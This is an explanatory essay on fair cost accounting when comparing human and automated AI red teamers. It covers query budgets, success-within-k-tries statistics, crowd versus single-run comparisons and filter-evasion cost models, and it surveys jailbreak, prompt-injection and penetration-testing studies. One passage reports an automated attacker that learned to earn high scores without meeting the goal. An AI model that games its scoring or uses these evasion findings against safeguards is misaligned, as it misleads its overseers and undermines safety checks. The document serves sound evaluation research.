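# Fair cost accounting when comparing human and machine evaluators of AI safety

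## Human and machine evaluators, and why their costs are hard to compare

AI red teaming means trying to make an AI model fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red teamer may try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page obeys it. At first people did most of this work by hand. Automated systems now do much of it, and researchers often compare the two and report that one finds more failures. That result depends on how the resources used by each side are counted, which is difficult because people and machines use different kinds.

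An evaluator is a person, team or automated system that searches an AI model for unsafe behaviour or grades its behaviour. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the inputs, from automated red teaming, in which AI models or templates generate them. Much work combines the two, with people writing a first set of inputs and a model generating variations on them. The target is the model or program under test. A query is one input to the target and the target's response, and a campaign is one complete round of testing against one target.

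A person or a model also has to decide whether each response counts as a failure. Human red teamers often grade the responses they get, but automated campaigns usually use another AI model because there are too many responses for people to read. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), for example, used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade 20,812 responses in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Microsoft's experience, machine graders work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction, where the company had to bring in specialists. A campaign described as "automated" may therefore include many hours of human work.

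One evaluator outperforms another when it gets more of some result from the same amount of a resource, or the same result from less. Published comparisons differ in which resource they measure. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) measures time. It reports that an automated system from the security company Dreadnode ran 674 attacks in about three hours, which the paper presents as a cut from weeks to hours. That could be true even if the system found fewer weaknesses than a manual team would have. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) bases its argument partly on money, comparing one AI agent that costs $18.21 an hour with an average American salary of $125,034 a year for the human job.

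Some comparisons of human and machine evaluators are published without any measure of the resources used. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. The announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded on 84% of the scenarios in a replica of a public competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It doesn't report the number of queries, hours or dollars behind either result.

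In the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on these scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target, and much better when it could query the target. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, which a success percentage does not reflect. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-Red breaks more of these scenarios than people do, but it does not show which evaluator costs less.

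### Five resources, and when the spending happens

Queries are the easiest resource to count, since the target's log records them whether a person or a machine sends them. But a person may think for ten minutes before sending a query, and an automated system may do a lot of computing for each one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, used an automated search in which one AI model wrote candidate inputs and another scored the results. Calls to those two models do not go to the target, so a count of queries leaves them out.

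Elapsed time is the time from start to finish, however many people or machines work in parallel. Expert hours are the total working time of every skilled person involved. If ten specialists work in parallel for eight hours, the elapsed time is eight hours and the total is 80 expert hours. The cost of an expert hour also varies. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's work.

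Computing is harder to measure. One option is machine time, the processor-hours summed over all machines. Another is tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks using a cost curve, which plots results against the amount of a resource used. Theirs plotted successful attacks against the tokens each attacker had used. The two performed similarly on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to succeed at more. This comparison works because both attackers are language models, but it can't include a human team, whose work isn't measured in tokens.

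Setup is all the work done before testing starts. For a machine, this means training, tool building and tuning. For people, Ahmad and colleagues list choosing the testers, deciding which version of the model they will see, and giving them interfaces, instructions and guidance on how to document what they find. Even a change that costs almost nothing compared with a training run, such as rewriting a page of instructions, can affect the result. Feffer and colleagues ran simulated attacks with one attacking model and one algorithm, and varied only the instructions. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The examples appeared alongside other features of the instructions, so they may not explain the whole difference.

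Setup work consists of hours and computing, so it overlaps with the other resources, but it needs its own entry because it is done once, before testing begins. A team that tests twenty targets can spread the setup cost over twenty campaigns, while the running cost recurs in each one. Checking cost is the cost of confirming that reported failures are real and distinct, and it tends to grow with the number of reports. Automatic scoring does not remove it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated attacker learned to earn high scores without achieving the goal the scores were meant to measure, and the organisers of the study's human competition needed human judges for appeals when the automatic scoring failed.

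Cost comparisons also depend on whether a paper reports a budget, which is what an evaluator was allowed to use, or an expenditure, which is what it actually used. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had a budget of 800 queries for each scenario. Most of the time it did not use them all, and its progress flattened after 100 to 200. Dividing its successes by the budget would make it look as if it used several times more queries than it did.

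Software engineers have dealt with this kind of problem for decades when comparing automated testing tools, with no human testers involved. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, usually to try to make it crash. Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm that scores each test and improves on the best, as the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* does. A simple fuzzer chooses inputs almost at random and can run a great many per second, while a cleverer tester uses computing time to choose each input and so runs fewer. Giving both the same number of tests favours the cleverer one, because the time it takes to choose inputs isn't counted. The simple fuzzer may catch up or win if both run for the same number of hours instead.

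### Limits in hours and limits in queries

Two fuzzers can run on the same machine for the same length of time, but organisers seldom set even a common limit for people and machines. Feffer and colleagues reviewed the instructions in 228 works on AI red teaming, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated. People mostly have a time limit, which ranges from 30 minutes in a crowdsourcing task to two weeks. A few exercises added other rules. One capped each message at 30 words, and another gave no points for conversations that ran past a set number of turns. Automated systems usually have a limit on queries or iterations. PAIR, a widely used automated method, stops at 20 queries. Some methods have no explicit limit and run until the attack succeeds or progress stops.

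The ranges in Feffer and colleagues' review suggest that human and machine evaluations rarely state their limits in the same unit. Feffer and colleagues do not count how many comparisons have this problem, and they sort only nine of the 38 manual works by duration: two took under an hour, four took hours to days, and three took weeks. They also had only public reports to work from, and these differ widely in how much they disclose. Still, the mismatch has an obvious cause. In their reading, limits on people keep an exercise consistent and fair to the participants, while limits on automated systems hold down the computing bill. Neither purpose requires a measure that works for both. A half-hour session may contain five queries or fifty, and 20 queries may take a minute or an afternoon, so a time limit can't be converted directly into a query limit.

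*The Attacker Moves Second* reports difficulty comparing its human competition with its automated search. A common measure is the number of attempts before the first success. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, yet they may still take less time or find more weaknesses in total. People write slowly, but their speed is a poor indicator of how good their attacks are. An open competition also draws both experts and beginners, so averaging over all of them can make human red teaming look weaker than it is.

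How far the measures can pull apart is visible in data from Crucible, a platform where Dreadnode hosts security puzzles built around AI models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges. They treated each user's work on each challenge as one case. Cases with any automation ended in a solution 69.5% of the time, and purely manual cases 47.6% of the time, so on that measure automation wins clearly. But automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. And when people solved a challenge by hand, they were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. (The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, although its own medians give nearly eight.)

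All three numbers need qualifying. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve by hand in five minutes, so the automated cases lean towards hard challenges and the quick manual solutions towards easy ones. They measure time from a user's first submission, which leaves out any time spent writing the program beforehand. The gap in attempts is also partly a product of the method, because the first rules for sorting sessions labelled those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. The higher success rate is probably real, since it held on most challenges, but the data don't include the working time it required.

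### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows the conflict without these complications. A human team and a machine each test the same target, a query costs $0.01, and the human team's hours include time spent confirming its findings.

| | Human team | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, once | 20 expert hours | 300 expert hours and $40,000 of computing |
| Queries per campaign | 2,000 | 500,000 |
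| Elapsed time per campaign | 30 days | 2 days |
| Expert hours per campaign | 200 | 100, all of them for checking |
| Confirmed failures per campaign | 12 | 20 |

The human team finds 6 failures per thousand queries, 150 times as many as the machine's 0.04. This rate is what matters to anyone testing a service that blocks an account after a few suspicious messages.

The human team finds 0.4 failures per day of testing and the machine finds 10, or 25 times as many. This ratio would matter to a developer with a release date two weeks away, because the human team would not finish in time. But the machine's two days cover only the search, and one person working eight hours a day would need another twelve and a half working days to do the checking.

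Comparing failures found per expert hour gives a third result. In the first campaign, the human team uses 220 hours, including setup, and finds 12 failures, or about 5.5 per hundred hours. The machine takes 400 expert hours to find 20 failures, or 5 per hundred. The human team is slightly ahead on this measure, which leaves out the $40,000 of computing and the $5,000 that the machine's queries cost in each campaign.

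Neither side dominates the other in the economic sense, which would require doing at least as well on results and on every cost, and better on at least one. The machine finds more and finishes sooner, while the human team sends fewer queries and, in the first campaign, needs fewer expert hours. A writer could therefore make either one look better by choosing a suitable denominator, even if every number were accurate.

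The choice of which hours to count can change the comparison just as much. If the setup hours are left out, because the tools already exist or nobody recorded the hours, the machine finds 20 failures per hundred expert hours and the human team finds 6. If the machine's checking hours are left out too, it appears to need no expert time.

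## Queries and tries: what counts as one attempt

In the invented example, the human team found 150 times as many failures per query as the machine. Such a ratio is only useful if the same definition of success applies to both and a query costs about the same for each.

A goal is a specific thing an evaluator wants the target to do, such as write a phishing email. A try is one complete attempt at a goal. It may be a single query or a ten-query conversation leading up to the request, so a limit of 100 queries could allow 100 tries or only ten. "Attack success rate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the share of tries that succeed or the share of goals achieved. Suppose an evaluator makes five tries at each of ten goals, and ten of the 50 tries succeed. The success rate over tries is 20%. The rate over goals is also 20% if all the successes fall on two goals, but it is 100% if each goal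 has one.

Papers on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, mostly report "attack success rate" as the share of goals achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that the name suggests a share of attacks instead. In the papers they reviewed, definitions were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation.

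### Success within k tries

Let p be the chance that one try at a goal succeeds, so that the try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. Success within k tries means that at least one of them succeeds, so its probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Making more tries raises the chance of at least one success, even though the chance that any single try succeeds stays the same. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 90 tries give a 60% chance of at least one success. With 392 tries, the chance is 98%, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02.

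The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the result of one try doesn't affect the next. This is roughly true when a program repeatedly sends the same request to a model whose answers vary at random, but not when an evaluator learns between tries. Someone who reads a refusal and finds a better approach has a higher chance on the next try, so the formula will underestimate their success. A program that sends slight variations on an input that the target reliably refuses will do worse than the formula predicts. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in language-model evaluation, warns that near-duplicates, independent samples and adaptive attacks produce different curves.

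Some researchers use a stricter rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all k tries succeed, which has probability p^k and becomes less likely as k grows. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The usual rule suits a developer who worries about a single harmful answer, while the stricter one measures how reliable an attack is.

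### Goals of unequal difficulty

A test normally covers many goals, and p differs between them. If each of 100 goals has a p of 0.01, 392 tries at each will achieve about 98 of them. If ten of the goals have a p of 0.1 and the other 90 have a p of 0, the average is still 0.01, but 392 tries at each will achieve only ten.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak tries on 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every try had failed fell exponentially as tries increased, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over all requests improved much more slowly, because a small share of very hard requests needed a great many tries. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception because the attack eventually succeeded on every request, so no very hard requests slowed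 the average.

Two methods can therefore change places as the number of tries grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that did better on a single try had fallen behind by the fifteenth. To predict such changes, they assume that p varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If S is the share of goals achieved within n tries, their estimate for a larger number N is

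1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α,

where α is a number fitted to the data, and is small when many goals are close to impossible. Suppose an evaluator achieves 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The estimate for 1,000 tries is 84%. Treating all the goals as equally hard would give 99.99%. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted α belongs to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to measure it again.

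### When two success rates are comparable

A success rate describes what happened on particular goals with a particular number of tries. The claim that one method is better than another goes further. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can support such a claim only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, which would be unacceptable however many patients took part.

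The second condition can fail even when both sides get the same number of tries. The judge may make more mistakes on one method's outputs, or the goals may not be harmful. For a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allowed.

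Their main example of the first problem is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced Generation Exploitation. The paper reports a success rate on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for GCG, an established rival. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings of the target. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a second model judged whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation on each request and then judged a single response. So the 0.89 is in effect the rate of success within 392 tries, while the 0.31 is the rate of success on one try.

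By the formula, 392 tries turn a 1% chance of success into a 98% chance of at least one success, so Generation Exploitation could have reached a very high score without making any single response much more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also keep its best result from 392 of the 500 inputs it produced along the way. Generation Exploitation might still score higher, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

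To test where the gain came from, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed at around 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's answers vary at random). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but on others they raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which was more likely to produce a success over 49 tries. The settings helped mainly because the method allowed so many tries.

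Counting responses is also unfair to Generation Exploitation in one respect, because it leaves out GCG's 500 optimisation steps. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one optimisation step can take up to about 100 times as much computing as generating one 256-token response. At that upper limit, 500 steps would use as much computing as 50,000 responses. GCG may well have used more computing overall, even though it had far fewer tries at each goal.

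### The repeated-sampling baseline

Researchers can find out how much of a result comes from the number of tries by sending the plain request, with no attack applied, just as many times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and gave each method about 50 tries at a goal, but scored the plain requests on only one response each. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single response to the plain requests and 88% for the best of the 17 methods, with most of the others below 60%.

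Repetition alone came close to the best elaborate method and seems to have beaten most of the rest. The comparison is inexact because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They also used a temperature of 2.0, which makes answers unusually erratic. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence, so part of the 83% does not represent unsafe behaviour.

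Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, between 50% and 100% of the requests succeeded at least once, depending on how they graded the answers. One author, reading the answers informally, estimated about 42%. Both tests used a small model from 2023, and newer models may refuse more consistently.

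The same effect can distort comparisons between people and machines. If every attempt at a Crucible puzzle had a 1% chance of success, whether a person or a machine made it, an average automated session, with about 472 attempts, would succeed 99% of the time, and an average manual session, with eight, would succeed 8% of the time. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and people solved nearly half of the real puzzles by hand. But when one side has made about 60 times as many attempts, a higher success rate alone is not evidence of greater skill.

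### Limits on turns, retries and restarts

In an attack that unfolds over a conversation, an evaluator can use a query to continue the conversation, reword the last message, or start afresh. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much limits on these options matter by running five automated methods on 159 goals under two budgets. The larger budget followed each method's original paper and allowed up to 50 queries per goal. The smaller one allowed at most ten queries and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table gives the share of goals each method achieved against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

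| Method | Up to 50 queries | At most 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% |

X-Teaming leads Crescendo by almost 14 points under the larger budget and trails it by almost eight under the smaller one. Both results use the same kind of five-point grading, so a difference in judges probably doesn't explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that the smaller budget prevents X-Teaming from restarting with a new strategy. Crescendo scored higher with the smaller budget, which suggests that gaps of about five points could be due to chance.

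Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal with two other methods, rewriting and DeepInception, which they tested on a small model, Vicuna, with 50 goals. Rewriting achieved 64% of the goals and DeepInception 32%, but rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per goal, across five separate searches, and DeepInception only one. When both had at most five responses, DeepInception achieved 66% and rewriting 16%. The reversal isn't due only to the number of responses, because rewriting also went from five starting points to one. They also did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary.

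DeepInception's improvement also provides a small test of the formula. If every goal had a 32% chance of success on each try, five tries would achieve 85% of the goals. The actual figure was 66%, as one would expect if some goals are much harder than others.

Even with the same limit on responses, the two methods did different amounts of work. Rewriting also calls the model to reword its requests and to check for refusals, and DeepInception does neither. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) lists the computation that a single step in an automated attack may require: running the target, calculating how to adjust the input, running a second model that writes the next input, and running a judge. It proposes adding these up as arithmetic operations. This measure puts very different programs on one scale, but it has no way to include a person.

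### Queries that cost different amounts

Even two queries to the same target can differ in cost, partly because of length. A chatbot processes the whole conversation before each reply, so the tenth message takes more computing than the first, and a provider that charges by the token will charge more for it. Queries also differ in how much the evaluator learns from them. A confidence score from a filter shows how close an input came to getting through, so ten queries to a filter that returns one may be worth more than a hundred to a filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked".

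The risk of detection can matter more than either. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied programs that alter a prohibited image until an automatic filter lets it through. Researchers had been ranking these programs by their total number of queries. On a real platform, though, an image that passes costs the sender almost nothing, while one that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. In the programs they examined, the filter flagged half or more of the queries. They proposed a different measure:

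cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

They then compared an existing program, RayS, with a version they had redesigned to trigger fewer flags, using 200 images and a commercial detector of sexual content. To get images past the detector with the same typical amount of alteration, RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. With the base cost set at 1, the totals depend on the extra cost of a flag as follows.

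| Extra cost of a flag | RayS | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |
| 1,000 | 172,225 | 79,311 |

RayS is cheaper than the redesigned version only if a flag adds less than about 0.92 times the base cost of a query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Facebook did, RayS would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned version about 12. These account numbers are calculated from Facebook's rule, because the experiment used another company's detector, which didn't punish anyone for flagged images.

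Ignoring ordinary queries would also be a mistake. Some of the other redesigned programs cut flagged queries by less than half but sent hundreds of times as many queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of X (formerly Twitter), which allows 2,400 posts a day per account. An attack with 100 flagged queries might use up ten accounts. If it also made a million unflagged queries, it would need about 400 more accounts to send them all in one day. With a single account, they would take 417 days. Salmani and colleagues therefore let the cost ratio be set for each application and adapt the search to it.

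These experiments compare programs that attack image filters, so they don't show how often a person or a machine testing a chatbot would trigger a flag. The rates for people and machines could easily differ. Reporting total and flagged queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, lets readers weight each count to fit their own case.

### When equal query counts are fair

Giving a person and a machine the same number of queries is fair when access to the target is the scarce resource. Access is scarce when the provider watches for abuse and closes accounts, or when each query is expensive. The attacker can still think for as long as they like between messages, so the test doesn't need to count thinking time.

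When queries are cheap and unmonitored, the same rule favours the evaluator that puts the most work into each query. That is often a person, but it may be a program like GCG that does a lot of computing before it submits anything. The rule also removes a fast evaluator's main advantage, which is that it can fail many times and keep trying. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 lost its lead over the human red teamers when it couldn't try its attacks on the target.

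Suppose a person takes three hours to write 20 queries aimed at one goal, each with a 5% chance of success, and a machine sends one query per second, each with a 0.2% chance. If both stop at 20 queries, the person succeeds 64% of the time and the machine 4%. But if the machine keeps going, it overtakes the person after 513 queries, in less than nine minutes. If the provider closes an account after ten refusals and neither evaluator can open another, the person has a 40% chance of success and the machine 2%.

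## One expert, a crowd or one run: who is being compared

The last example compared one person with one machine. Published studies often have dozens or hundreds of human participants, so "humans succeeded 75% of the time" may describe the average participant, the best participant, or the whole group, where a goal counts as achieved if anyone achieved it. The machine's score may likewise come from one run, the average of several runs, or the best of several.

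In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ten security professionals each spent about ten hours looking for flaws in a university's computer network. The researchers also ran ARTEMIS, an AI agent system they had built, on the same network. Its better configuration found 9 valid flaws in ten hours. The average professional found 6.9, the best two found 13 each, and the ten together found 49 different ones. ARTEMIS therefore found more flaws than the average professional, fewer than the best two, and less than a fifth as many as the whole group, which worked about ten times as many hours.

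The comparison also depends on which machine run is used. The researchers tested ARTEMIS in two configurations, which used different AI models. One found 9 valid flaws, cost $59 an hour and came second overall on a score that also took severity and difficulty into account. The other found 6, cost $18.21 an hour and came seventh. The paper's abstract reports the second place and the cost of $18 an hour, but these came from different configurations.

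### What pooling does

The formula for success within k tries also applies to a group of k people. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of achieving a goal, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 99.4%.

Picking out the best participant tends to overstate that person's skill, because the top score is likely to include some luck. Suppose 100 equally skilled people each attempt 20 goals and achieve one on average. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of them achieves four or more by luck alone. That person looks at least four times as good as the average, but would probably achieve about one in a fresh test. Real participants differ in skill, so a winner's lead is rarely all luck, but the top score is likely to include more luck as the crowd grows. The same applies to the best of many machine runs.

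Pooled work also includes duplicates. Working separately, the ten professionals listed 69 valid flaws, but only 49 were distinct. The group therefore found 4.9 distinct flaws per member, while the average member working alone found 6.9. A group can find far more flaws in total than any one person and still find fewer per hour than its average member.

### Why people and runs are not independent

The 99.4% figure assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently of the others. If everyone can achieve the same one goal in twenty and no one can achieve the rest, 100 people together achieve 5% of the goals, the same as each person alone. Real groups fall between full independence and this complete overlap.

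The university study has signs of both. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that they searched in different places. They also shared blind spots. None of the ten exploited an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, while both configurations of ARTEMIS exploited it from the command line. Eight of the ten found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS found it only when the researchers gave it hints. More people with the same browsers would probably not have helped much with the old server, nor would more runs of the same system have helped much with the graphical flaw.

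Data from a public competition give a rough idea of how far a real crowd's attempts are from being independent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people tried prompt injections on AI agents. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts succeeded. If participants had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%.

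Several things could account for the shortfall. Some scenarios were harder than others, participants chose where to spend their effort, and they could reuse whatever worked. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not variations. In a selection of the successful attacks, they found 63 close variants of one template, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These are closer to one discovery than to 63. The 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the crowd was effectively much smaller than 464.

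Repeated runs of one program have even more in common, since they use the same model, instructions and search method, but their results still vary by chance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The most reliable model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, so a single run would have had a 15% chance of falling short.

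The paper suggests making 100 runs and reporting a success rate with a confidence interval, and describes the cost as comparable to another system's $0.30 to $0.60 per run. Even 30 runs of each model reliably detect only large differences, such as 50% against about 86%. Few human studies could match that number, because experts are expensive and a person who has already attacked a target can't start again without remembering it.

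### A crowd against one search run

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares its human competition with its automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario combines a task for an AI agent, a goal for the attacker, a model and, in most cases, a defence. The result depends heavily on the unit of comparison.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios achieved |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
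| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One automated search run, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The paper's main text compares the first and third rows, 100% against 69%. Compared with individuals, the machine beats two people out of three. It trails the best individual by only about two scenarios (69% is 20 scenarios and 75% is about 22), which could easily be chance. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and since they chose to, they are probably more persistent than the typical participant.

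The 100% figure is solid for the crowd, but it comes from many attackers. Not everyone tried every scenario, so each usually had fewer than 500 attackers. The search ran only once on each scenario, with no restarts. According to the paper, results vary a lot between runs, and several independent runs would probably help significantly.

The paper doesn't report repeated runs on these scenarios, so how much they would help is unknown. If every run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would achieve 97% of them. If the search could never achieve the nine scenarios it failed, it would stay at 69% however many times it ran. The true figure could lie anywhere between these two.

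The paper also concludes that people as a group used queries more efficiently, with the best participant needing as few as 50. This comparison appears to give each participant a separate query allowance and to credit the group if anyone succeeds within it. If so, it counts the successes of the whole group but the queries of only one member. If 400 people used 50 queries each, the group would send 20,000 queries, compared with the machine's 800.

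Participants also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and according to the paper, equal numbers of attempts would have given a more reliable result. The scoring rewarded short inputs, with $200 for the shortest successful one on each challenge, so people had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. The crowd's success is more impressive because participants did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, whereas the automated search received the confidence score of any filter protecting the model.

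An average over all submissions would have hidden that success almost completely. In the competition's test of one defence with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. That average includes submissions from beginners as well as experts and, the authors suspect, from people who submitted the same thing repeatedly.

### Who chose to automate in Crucible

The success rates in the Crucible study, 69.5% with automation and 47.6% without, use yet another unit, counting one user's whole effort on one challenge as a single case. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The difference nearly disappears when each side's users are pooled. According to the solve rates in Mulla and colleagues' paper, manual users together solved 28 of the 30 challenges and automated users solved 29. But the manual side had about 18 times as many cases, so the pooled figures don't compare equal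 efforts either.

Users used automation in 5.2% of cases, or 347 of roughly 6,600. (The paper calls this a share of users in some places and of attacks in others, but the figure matches the number of cases.) Users chose whether to automate, and those who did were presumably better programmers than most, more determined, or both. They might have solved more challenges whatever method they used.

The published solve rates allow a rough check on the one kind of selection that Mulla and colleagues discuss, the tendency to automate only the harder challenges. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users and solved each at their usual rate, they would have succeeded about 48% of the time, close to their actual 47.6%. The gap between automated and manual users would still be about 21 points, or 17 leaving out two challenges that no manual user solved. The choice of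 challenge therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

Skill and persistence are harder to rule out, and the paper doesn't adjust for them. The median user made 18 attempts in total, the most active made 37,698, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Under the sorting rule for short sessions, a person who tries a challenge twice and leaves counts as a manual failure, and few people would write a program and then give up after two attempts.

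Differences in commitment between users could alone produce the whole gap between the automated and manual success rates. In a hypothetical example, committed users solve 69.5% of challenges whether they automate or not, and casual users solve 30%. If only committed users automate, and they also account for 45% of manual cases, the automated success rate is 69.5% and the manual rate is about 48%. These rates look just like the published ones, even though automation makes no difference in the example. The 30% and the 45% are invented, and the study has no measure of commitment to check them against.

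Selection could also work in the other direction. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user combined manual and automated sessions, and the study counted all of these as automated. Some of these users probably turned to a program after failing by hand, which would add harder cases to the automated group. The mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. But counting mixed cases as automated also credits automation with any solution that the user found by hand.

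A better test would compare the same user's automated and manual work on challenges of similar difficulty, or randomly assign people to a method. Mulla and colleagues report neither. They found that users who automated solved more challenges, but this does not establish that automation would help a given user solve more.

The difference in effort is also less certain than the published averages suggest. At the published average of 472.5 attempts each, the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the 214,271 in the whole dataset. If that total and the manual average of 8.0 are correct, the automated average is closer to 72. An automated session would then contain about nine times as many attempts as a manual one, on average, rather than about 60 times as many.

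### Which unit fits which question

A company deciding whether to hire one expert needs to know how a typical candidate performs and how much candidates vary. The best score in a study is a poor guide unless the company can identify the top performer in advance. In the university study, the better ARTEMIS configuration found more valid flaws than eight of the ten professionals, so a professional picked at random would probably have found fewer than the machine. But this was one run on one network, and the professionals had ten hours for a job that normally takes a week or two. A fair comparison is between one expert and a typical machine run, or as many runs as the expert's budget would pay for.

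For an organisation planning a competition, the right unit is the whole group, reported with its size. The 100% result in *The Attacker Moves Second* is good evidence that a few hundred people competing for prizes can break defences of this kind. A company choosing between a competition and an automated campaign would need a comparison of the crowd with many machine runs, preferably using varied models and instructions, and the total hours and queries for both sides.

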